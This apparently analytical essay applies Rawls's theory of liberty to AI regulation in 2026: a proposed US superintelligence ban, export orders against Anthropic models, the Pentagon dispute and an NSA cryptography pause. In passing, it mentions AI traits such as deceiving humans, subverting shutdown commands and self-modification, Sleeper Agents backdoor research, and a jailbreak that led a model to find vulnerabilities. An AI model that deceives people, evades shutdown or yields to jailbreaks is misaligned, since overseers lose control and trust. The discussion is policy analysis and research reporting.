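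Other findings suggest a real change but don't show that AI has taken over the research. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. He calls the extrapolation naive, and it is weak evidence by itself because it relies on only one year of faster progress to predict the next.

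Strictly, the race to build more capable AI does not fall under Rawls's exception for a fast-growing intolerant sect, because the companies already profess to accept equal liberty. Improving a model is also not the same as gaining followers or soldiers.

Faster AI progress gives institutions less time to respond. Suppose a legislature needs two years to draft and pass a law based on today's models. At the earlier rate of progress, models would be two years further on when the law took effect. At 1.9 times that rate, they would have made the equivalent of 3.8 years of progress, and at 1.1 times, 2.2 years. Legislators can allow for this by writing rules that apply to whatever a new model can do, or by slowing all developers equally. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to do the second. Neither measure requires proof that a company is an enemy of freedom.

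### Is extinction a loss of liberty?

Under Rawls's constitutional-crisis test, only a threat to basic liberties can justify restricting political speech, and an emergency such as a war is not enough. Human extinction seems to be both a threat to basic liberties and an emergency, because it would end every liberty but could come from a physical disaster unrelated to politics.

If every threat to life counted as a threat to liberty, the test would exclude very little. A flood ends its victims' liberties, and a government could use it as a reason to silence people who criticise the dams. But survivors of a flood can still govern themselves, whereas extinction would destroy free institutions permanently. So it seems right to count extinction as a loss of liberty, even if nobody intended to take liberty away.

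The test would still not be met today. Parliaments can pass laws on AI, courts can enforce them, and voters can remove representatives who refuse to act. If AI systems ever prevented governments from acting, there would be a constitutional crisis, but restricting speech would then probably be useless. This defect in the test is not frightening, because people can act before a crisis by limiting the size of training runs, which does not restrict political speech.

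Rawls's right of self-protection also gives citizens a strong reason to regulate a careless manufacturer, because that right applies to danger from carelessness as well as from a hostile sect. Regulating the manufacturer does not imply that he is intolerant or take away his right to a fair trial.

For the leading AI companies in December 2026, the standards give these results:

| Standard | What it requires | Is it met? |
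|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | The companies reject equal liberty for others and would deny it if they had the power | No. They profess support for democracy, and imposing a risk is a different wrong |
| Toleration rule | The restricted group is intolerant, and others sincerely and with reason believe that their security and free institutions are in danger | No. The companies are not intolerant, whatever the danger |
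| Public-evidence requirement | Evidence and reasoning that all citizens can accept | Yes for break-ins and other observed harms; not for a prediction of extinction |
| Fast-growth exception | An intolerant group grows too fast to become loyal to free institutions | No, but faster progress leaves less time to make laws |
| Constitutional-crisis test | Free institutions cannot work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves | No. Legislatures and courts can still act |
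| Ordinary regulation of training | A sufficient reason, with no basic liberty restricted | Yes for reporting, testing and licensing rules; stricter limits depend on their cost and on how much risk they remove |

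## The proposed American ban on superintelligent AI

Training a frontier model is not a basic liberty, so a legislature needs only a sufficient reason to limit it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI, and punish some violators with up to 20 years in prison.

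### What the bill would do

Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that only "match" people across many tasks, and gave overthrowing or undermining the American government as an example of disempowerment.

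The first definition doesn't specify which humans AI is compared with. Some models already on sale may outperform an average adult on most work done at a keyboard, but they probably don't outperform the best specialist in every field.

The bill would also ban any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, there are six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.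 Common Dreams adds the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations, so it would stop large companies but not a student with a laptop. A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month.

The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would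 write weak rules.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that he also wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

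### Which clauses touch a basic liberty

According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system. None of these prohibitions covers advocacy, so a company's founder could still argue that superintelligence would cure every disease and campaign to repeal the law.

The ban on development mostly restricts industrial production, and the duty to submit plans resembles the duty to get a building permit. Taken literally, though, the wording would also cover some safety research. For *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to hide what it would later do, and the ability to deceive humans is one of the listed traits. Freedom of thought protects their right to reason and write about deceptive AI, but it does not entitle them to keep any particular machine. Still, such experiments are part of the reason legislators know that safety training can miss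 hidden behaviour. A sensible law would license some laboratories to run them, as countries license laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Possession is more delicate, because many people keep AI models on their own computers. Suppose a teacher downloads a free model to mark homework, and somebody later shows that it can also break into networks. Rawls's list of basic liberties includes personal property and freedom from arbitrary seizure. Neither gives her a right to keep something dangerous, just as neither would let her keep nerve gas. But to enforce a rule about files, police might have to search private homes, whereas they can enforce a rule about data centres by inspecting a few hundred large buildings.

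The ban on funding would prevent an investor from paying for a banned system, but would not affect donations to a group that argues for building one. The ban on deploying covers two different acts. A company can sell access to a model it keeps on its own machines, or it can post the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download, which looks much like publishing.

### Would it criminalize existing AI?

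Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are among the listed traits, so by the sponsors' own description, the leading companies' current models would be illegal.

This criticism seems right about the wording, and it exposes a conflict within the bill. The pause is meant to let companies resume advanced work once they have a charter. But if their models already have a precursor trait, the ban on that trait would still apply, so a charter would help them little. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he may not want the list to cover as much as it seems to.

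Reason also objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. This objection is less persuasive, because laws often forbid possessing dangerous things. Since 2004, American law has punished unauthorised possession of smallpox virus with at least 25 years in prison, even if no one falls ill, and few people would want the law to wait until someone does.

A laboratory can tell whether a vial contains smallpox, but no agreed test shows whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. Developers also cannot always predict what a model will be able to do. This matters because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. That is a reasonable standard for a manager who releases a model despite their own tests showing that it can attack hospitals, but it is harder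 to apply to one who had to guess what "greatly" meant.

Rawls treats this as a question of liberty, writing in section 38 of *A Theory of Justice* that if criminal statutes are vague, "what we are at liberty to do is likewise vague and imprecise". Staying out of prison unless one has broken a clear law is a basic liberty, even though building AI is not. Legislators could keep the ban and meet the objection by having the department publish a test for each trait and reserving prison for people who ignore a failed test.

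The sponsors' case rests largely on what the industry admits. Sanders said that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar added that no other industry is governed by voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Some employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

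This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the companies. It supports a permanent ban only if no later safety research could make superintelligence acceptable, or if people could not be trusted to recognise when research had done so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency since 2023 and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written before the sponsors released the bill's text, he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

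Any later Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban by an ordinary vote. But a five-year pause ends unless its supporters renew it, while a permanent ban lasts until its opponents can assemble a majority. If building superintelligent AI is a mistake, it might be an irreversible one, so it is reasonable to put the burden of winning a vote on the people who want to go ahead.

The ban is harder to defend as a unilateral measure. If companies in other countries kept building, Americans would bear the whole burden of the ban and get only part of the protection. President Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, and Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)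 that Britain has a bill of its own. We can't use the theory of liberty to determine whether an American ban would make international agreements more likely, because that is a question about diplomacy.

### When American courts treat code as speech

In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, the government told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to post it on the internet. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) two of three appeals judges agreed with him. They reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint because it let officials stop publication in advance, with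 few limits on their discretion. But they added, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting ruling. Officials had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post it online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does when run, if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. A third court applied similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program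 for unlocking DVDs.

American courts protect code when it communicates ideas to people, but let governments regulate what it does when it runs. Training a model falls almost entirely into the second category, because a company that runs 10,000 chips for a month isn't communicating anything to anyone.

Weights are harder to classify as speech, and no American appellate court appears to have decided whether they are. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way Bernstein's colleagues could read his program, and most people who download weights want to run the model. Some researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, so a court might find a little expression in them. Even then, a rule against posting the weights of a model that can design a nerve agent would probably survive under *Junger*, because the rule targets what the file does.

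Courts have begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects what AI models write. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, declined to dismiss the case and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

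Courts have had less difficulty when a person uses AI to make a point. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI-made parody of Kamala Harris. The parody was his speech, whatever tool he used to make it. A ban on superintelligence would take one possible tool away from people like Kohls without restricting what they may say. A law that banned models for criticising the president would be very different, even if legislators called it a safety rule.

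### Banning a training run and banning a paper

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that needs a hundredth of the usual computing power. Congress could ban companies from using the method to train advanced models, or ban her from publishing it.

Under the ban on training, a researcher can still explain her method, and others can still check it. Legislators can weigh the expected harm of training such a system against the drawbacks of banning it, as they would for a new pesticide. A company that thinks legislators have made a mistake can publish its reasons and ask them to change the law.

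The ban on the paper restricts speech because of its content. Rawls wrote his constitutional-crisis test for political speech, and a page of equations is not obviously political. But the paper has a political consequence, because its method would reduce the computation needed to train a model from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>24</sup>. That is below the bill's threshold for the pause, and 1,000 chips could do it in about a month. Voters and legislators who are not allowed to read the paper will go on believing that the threshold protects them.

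A defender of the ban can reply that the paper is dangerous for the same reason, since it tells hundreds of smaller companies how to escape the law. This objection is serious, but it would be stronger if withholding the paper were the only way to stop them. Congress could lower the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup>, or require anyone with more than a few hundred advanced chips to register. The researcher could also warn the regulator a few weeks before publishing, as people who find software flaws commonly warn the manufacturer.

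Bans on technical papers may not work for long either. In March 1979 a federal judge forbade *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case in September, after others had published much of the same information, and the magazine printed the article. But a ban on making hydrogen bombs is fairly easy to enforce even when everyone knows the principle, because the materials are rare and the factories are large. Large training runs are more like the factories than the article, at least until somebody discovers a method like the one in the example.

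### Milder measures

Several American states already regulate frontier AI companies without banning anything they build. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause.

| Measure | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
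| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period | Proposal |

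The state laws help mainly by producing evidence. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a government portal in New York under the RAISE Act, and the incident had counted as critical, the company would have had to report it within three days of learning of it. The Australian government learned of the real break-in only after about three months. Audits go further than reports because someone outside the company examines what it has done. None of these requirements would stop a company that filed the right documents from training a dangerous model.

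The milder laws affect speech more directly than the ban does, because they require companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to report a break-in seems much more likely to survive a court challenge, because it is closer to a factory's duty to report a chemical leak. By Rawls's standards it is hardly a restriction, because it takes away no citizen's chance to speak, vote or organise.

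Amodei's waiting period is the most original part of his plan. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If each new model takes six months to build with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace of progress by a third, while a 60-day wait would cut it by a quarter. The slowdown would be smaller if the company could do useful work with its older models while it waited. Still, the wait would leave time for a serious inspection, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study how fast the company's research was speeding up.

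David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company is shaping rules to suit itself. Costly assessments could burden a small rival more than Anthropic, but the waiting period would usually fall on one of the leaders, because it applies to whoever has just built a much stronger model. The plan restricts less than the ban, can begin before anyone has defined superintelligence, and treats every leading developer alike. Its weakness is that a government has to recognise a risky training run in time and be willing to stop it.

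In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be paced by how slowly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would therefore put more of the effort into institutional reform and into societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. For instance, a hospital that can keep treating patients after an attack shuts down its computers is safer whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or none at all.

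Resilience restricts nobody's liberty, so it needs no special justification, and much of it would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. It is less reassuring against the systems in the bill's second definition, because backup records do not help much against something that can disempower humanity. The three authors take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They expect society to feel the effects slowly, which would give governments time to adapt, but if they are wrong, a country that relied on resilience alone would find out late. Resilience is therefore useful alongside inspection and waiting periods, but it would be risky to rely on it instead of them.

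### Legislatures that still work

The constitutional-crisis test protects political speech as long as free institutions can still act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and a proposed ban is before Congress, which suggests that these institutions still work. Under this test, the government therefore may not silence people who argue for or against building superintelligence. The laws themselves can be justified without a crisis because they restrict training and release rather than speech.

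The first premise is weaker than it looks. California can make a company publish a safety framework, but this does not prove that Congress can take whatever steps are needed to preserve free institutions. Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency", Newsweek reported, but his bill still has poor prospects.

When a legislature declines to pass a bill, that doesn't show it is unable to pass it. Many members of Congress think the danger is exaggerated, or that China would gain from an American ban. They may be wrong, but that would not mean the constitution had failed. If every rejected safety bill counted as a crisis, anyone who lost a vote could demand emergency powers. There would be better evidence of a crisis if Congress passed a ban and the courts upheld it, but nobody could enforce it because a company's AI systems protected the company from the police.

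A more serious objection is that legislatures do work, but too slowly. A California state senator introduced the forerunner of SB 53 in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first attempt, and it mostly requires disclosure. Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, but the audits do not start until 2028, and a delay of that length does more harm as AI progress speeds up. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress considers the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, and wants a special committee of both chambers to address it.

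The objection is right about the delay, which makes it less certain that people can always restrict training before a crisis comes. Legislators would have to act early, on evidence that will still look incomplete. A waiting period that starts automatically would help, and so would a regulator with power to update its tests. Congress can grant and revoke that power, so the decision stays with people whom voters can remove.

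Delay in Congress does not justify restricting speech, because silencing people would not make it act faster. Much of what legislators know about these risks comes from people who spoke publicly, including employees who criticised their own companies and outside testers who disputed the companies' reports. Critics of the ban inform legislators too. Reason's article, for example, pointed out a conflict in the bill that its sponsors can still correct.

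## Government orders and requests to AI developers in 2026

On 12 June 2026, while Congress was still debating new laws on frontier AI, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, a toned-down version of Mythos 5, had gone on general sale three days earlier. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. It restored them on 1 July.

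### The June withdrawal order

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible.

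It is less clear that using a model counts as exporting it. The department's rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its code or weights. The department also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to justify a ban on all foreigners. In its defence, the department could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions.

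The letter gave no specific reason for the ban. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

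David Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner of both parties, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a different claim, that the real cause was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

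Independent testers could have settled much of this dispute by giving the same task to Fable and GPT-5.5 and comparing the results. The government issued its order without publishing any such comparison.

The department reviewed its order while negotiating privately with Anthropic. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. He cited his officials' evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

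Courts had little chance to intervene. Legion Legaltech, another company, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 statute also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agency actions, so challengers are mostly limited to arguing that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

By Rawls's standards, the order needed only a sufficient reason, because it restricted the sale of a service and left people free to say what they liked with other tools. It was also short. The government may well have had a sufficient reason, but nobody outside the government could tell. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Another developer could not have learned from it which jailbreaks would get its model withdrawn, so Rawls's point about vague criminal statutes applies here too.

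### Licensing by request

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, under a "voluntary framework". The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch in July.

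The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since developers now wait for permission that no statute requires. The former Trump official Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory without a statute. That gives officials a reason to prefer requests, because a company that agrees to one is unlikely to sue.

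The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the June order was simply revenge on Anthropic, which was already in court with the administration. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic received an order, but according to Sacks it had already declined a chance to act voluntarily.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October Adam Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

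Officials have a fair argument for keeping some of the framework secret, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But they could keep the tests secret and still publish which models must be tested and what happens to those that fail.

### The Pentagon and its critic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when officials asked the company to let the armed forces use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei defended these two restrictions in emails to officials, and wrote and spoke publicly about the dangers of both uses.

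On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days, under a power Congress had created in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

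Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the measures in March. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, she ruled that they violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that officials had penalised the company without first giving it a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory powers. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and its claims against some of the agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case, about a different rule, was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

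The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. It then argued that it had lost trust in the company, citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

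Michael's memorandum also raised the possibility of hidden biases, which is a reasonable worry given the *Sleeper Agents* results. But any supplier's model could have this problem, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The risk is a reason to test every supplier's models, not to punish one supplier that had criticised the government.

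Rawls's toleration rule requires a fear to be both sincere and reasonable, and the government's fear may not have been sincere. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began using an Anthropic model. She found these dealings inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

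The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as Lin stressed, and no company has a basic liberty to sell software to an army. If Hegseth had moved the work to another company, he would have restricted only commerce, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Instead, officials imposed a permanent, government-wide penalty on a company because of what it had said about surveillance and weapons, which restricts political speech. Rawls's constitutional-crisis test would allow that only if free institutions could no longer work, and nobody claimed that. The statute also required officials to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record shows which alternatives they considered.

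### A request to pause research

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether they all did.

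On 2 December the NSA publicly warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies described no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes. Both statements could be true, since a serious danger may not be immediate, but the public had little information to judge by.

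Three days later the companies confirmed part of the story in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when" and had restricted access to the findings. They did not name any algorithm or announce a pause.

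The public evidence is better here than in the June case. Two competitors and the government agree that the weaknesses exist. The companies are also moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. This is expensive, and they would hardly need to do it just to appear powerful.

The request also comes closer to restricting speech than the June order did. A pause in "cryptography research" could stop companies from running models on thousands of chips to search for weaknesses, which Congress could regulate like a training run. It could also stop a mathematician from showing a colleague a proof that a cipher is weak, which is speech. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies.

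The NSA has sought voluntary restraint before. In 1981 a study group of academics and agency officials proposed that cryptographers send it their papers before publication. That proposal was public, so researchers could argue about it and refuse to take part. The 2026 request stayed secret for months, so outsiders could not challenge it during that time.

Companies can in principle refuse a request. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech that the officials disfavour. The published reports describe no threat over cryptography. But after the June order, an AI company might reasonably worry about the consequences of declining.

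### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Officials can reply that describing some dangers makes them worse. If the NSA named the weak algorithm, every hostile intelligence service with a capable model would know where to look for the flaw. Anyone could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocked it. This is a good argument, and Rawls's public-evidence requirement would be foolish if it obliged a government to publish instructions for an attack.

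But the argument justifies less secrecy than officials used. In June the Commerce Department could have named the statute, the general kind of danger and a date for reconsidering the order without helping hackers. The public read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Officials also had no need to withhold the technical evidence from Anthropic, which had built the model and would have to fix it.

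Courts have sometimes trusted officials too readily. In 1948 an American bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government said that releasing the accident report would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report without any judge reading it. The families obtained the declassified report about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

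A closed hearing would at least put the evidence before a judge, but the judge also needs to hear from the other side. America's secret surveillance court usually hears only from the government, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. The court was less compliant than that suggests, because officials changed or withdrew other applications when judges raised doubts. Still, in 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases.

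In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the person must learn enough about the case to give that lawyer useful instructions. Meeting this requirement should be easier with AI companies than with terrorism suspects, because the secret usually concerns the company's own model.

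Independent inspectors could answer technical questions that a judge cannot. In the June case, they could have tested the jailbreak on several models and published only whether Fable gave an attacker more help than the others. METR has already published judgments of Anthropic's safety claims, based partly on material the public cannot see. But METR worked with the company's consent, so inspectors would need a legal right of access and funding that neither the company nor the officials could cut off.

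Later disclosure would show whether the judge and the inspectors had been right. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline could work for a jailbreak. Replacing encryption in hospitals and banks may take years, so the mathematical details might have to stay secret for much longer. But the government could soon reveal what it had asked the companies to do and whether they had agreed.

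The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model, and perhaps to allow a congressional override. The override looks weakest, because the president could veto it. If orders expired after 30 days unless a judge renewed them, the government would have to persuade a judge to keep a restriction in place.

Even with these safeguards, citizens would have to take somebody's word for part of the evidence. But they could check how the inspectors were chosen and, eventually, how often they had been right. That seems enough to justify withdrawing a product for a few weeks. It is not enough to restrict political speech, which only a constitutional crisis can justify. A government should rarely need secret evidence of such a crisis, because people can generally see whether the legislature meets and whether officials obey the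 courts.

### When officials are the danger

Control over who gets the best AI could also help a government stay in power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Officials who did either would be denying their opponents equal political liberty, which would make them intolerant in Rawls's sense and give citizens grounds to restrain them.

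Limiting an official's powers requires less justification than limiting a citizen's liberties. The power to withdraw a model belongs to an office, and the officeholder has no basic liberty to use it. A law that makes a commerce secretary publish his criteria and answer to a judge leaves him as free as anyone else to speak, vote and worship. Like the old limits on standing armies, such a law can apply to every administration without implying that any of them has done wrong.

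The courts protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, but slowly. Some agencies cut off Claude the same day, while the first court order took about a month and the final judgment took six months. Anthropic could afford to fight, as its latest valuation topped $900 billion according to Fortune (2026). A start-up that depended on one government contract might have withdrawn its criticism immediately.

The government should still be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the June letter, Amodei himself had argued that it should have the power to block such models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A rule requiring a judge's approval within a week would provide such protection. The Commerce Department could still have had Fable withdrawn on the evening of 12 June, but by the 19th it would have had to show the jailbreak to a judge independent of the president.

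## Speech and political spending about the AI race

Officials sometimes need to stop the sale of a dangerous model at short notice. They have no similar need to stop people arguing about whether anyone should build one, and under Rawls's constitutional-crisis test they may not do so while free institutions still work. Some of the arguments are alarming, though. One well-known writer would have governments bomb data centres to prevent superintelligence, while others would welcome superintelligence as humanity's replacement.

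### From manifestos to blockades

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, that any slowdown "will cost lives", and that deaths caused by holding AI back are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. Although his language is harsh, he only asks people to build faster, which is legal.

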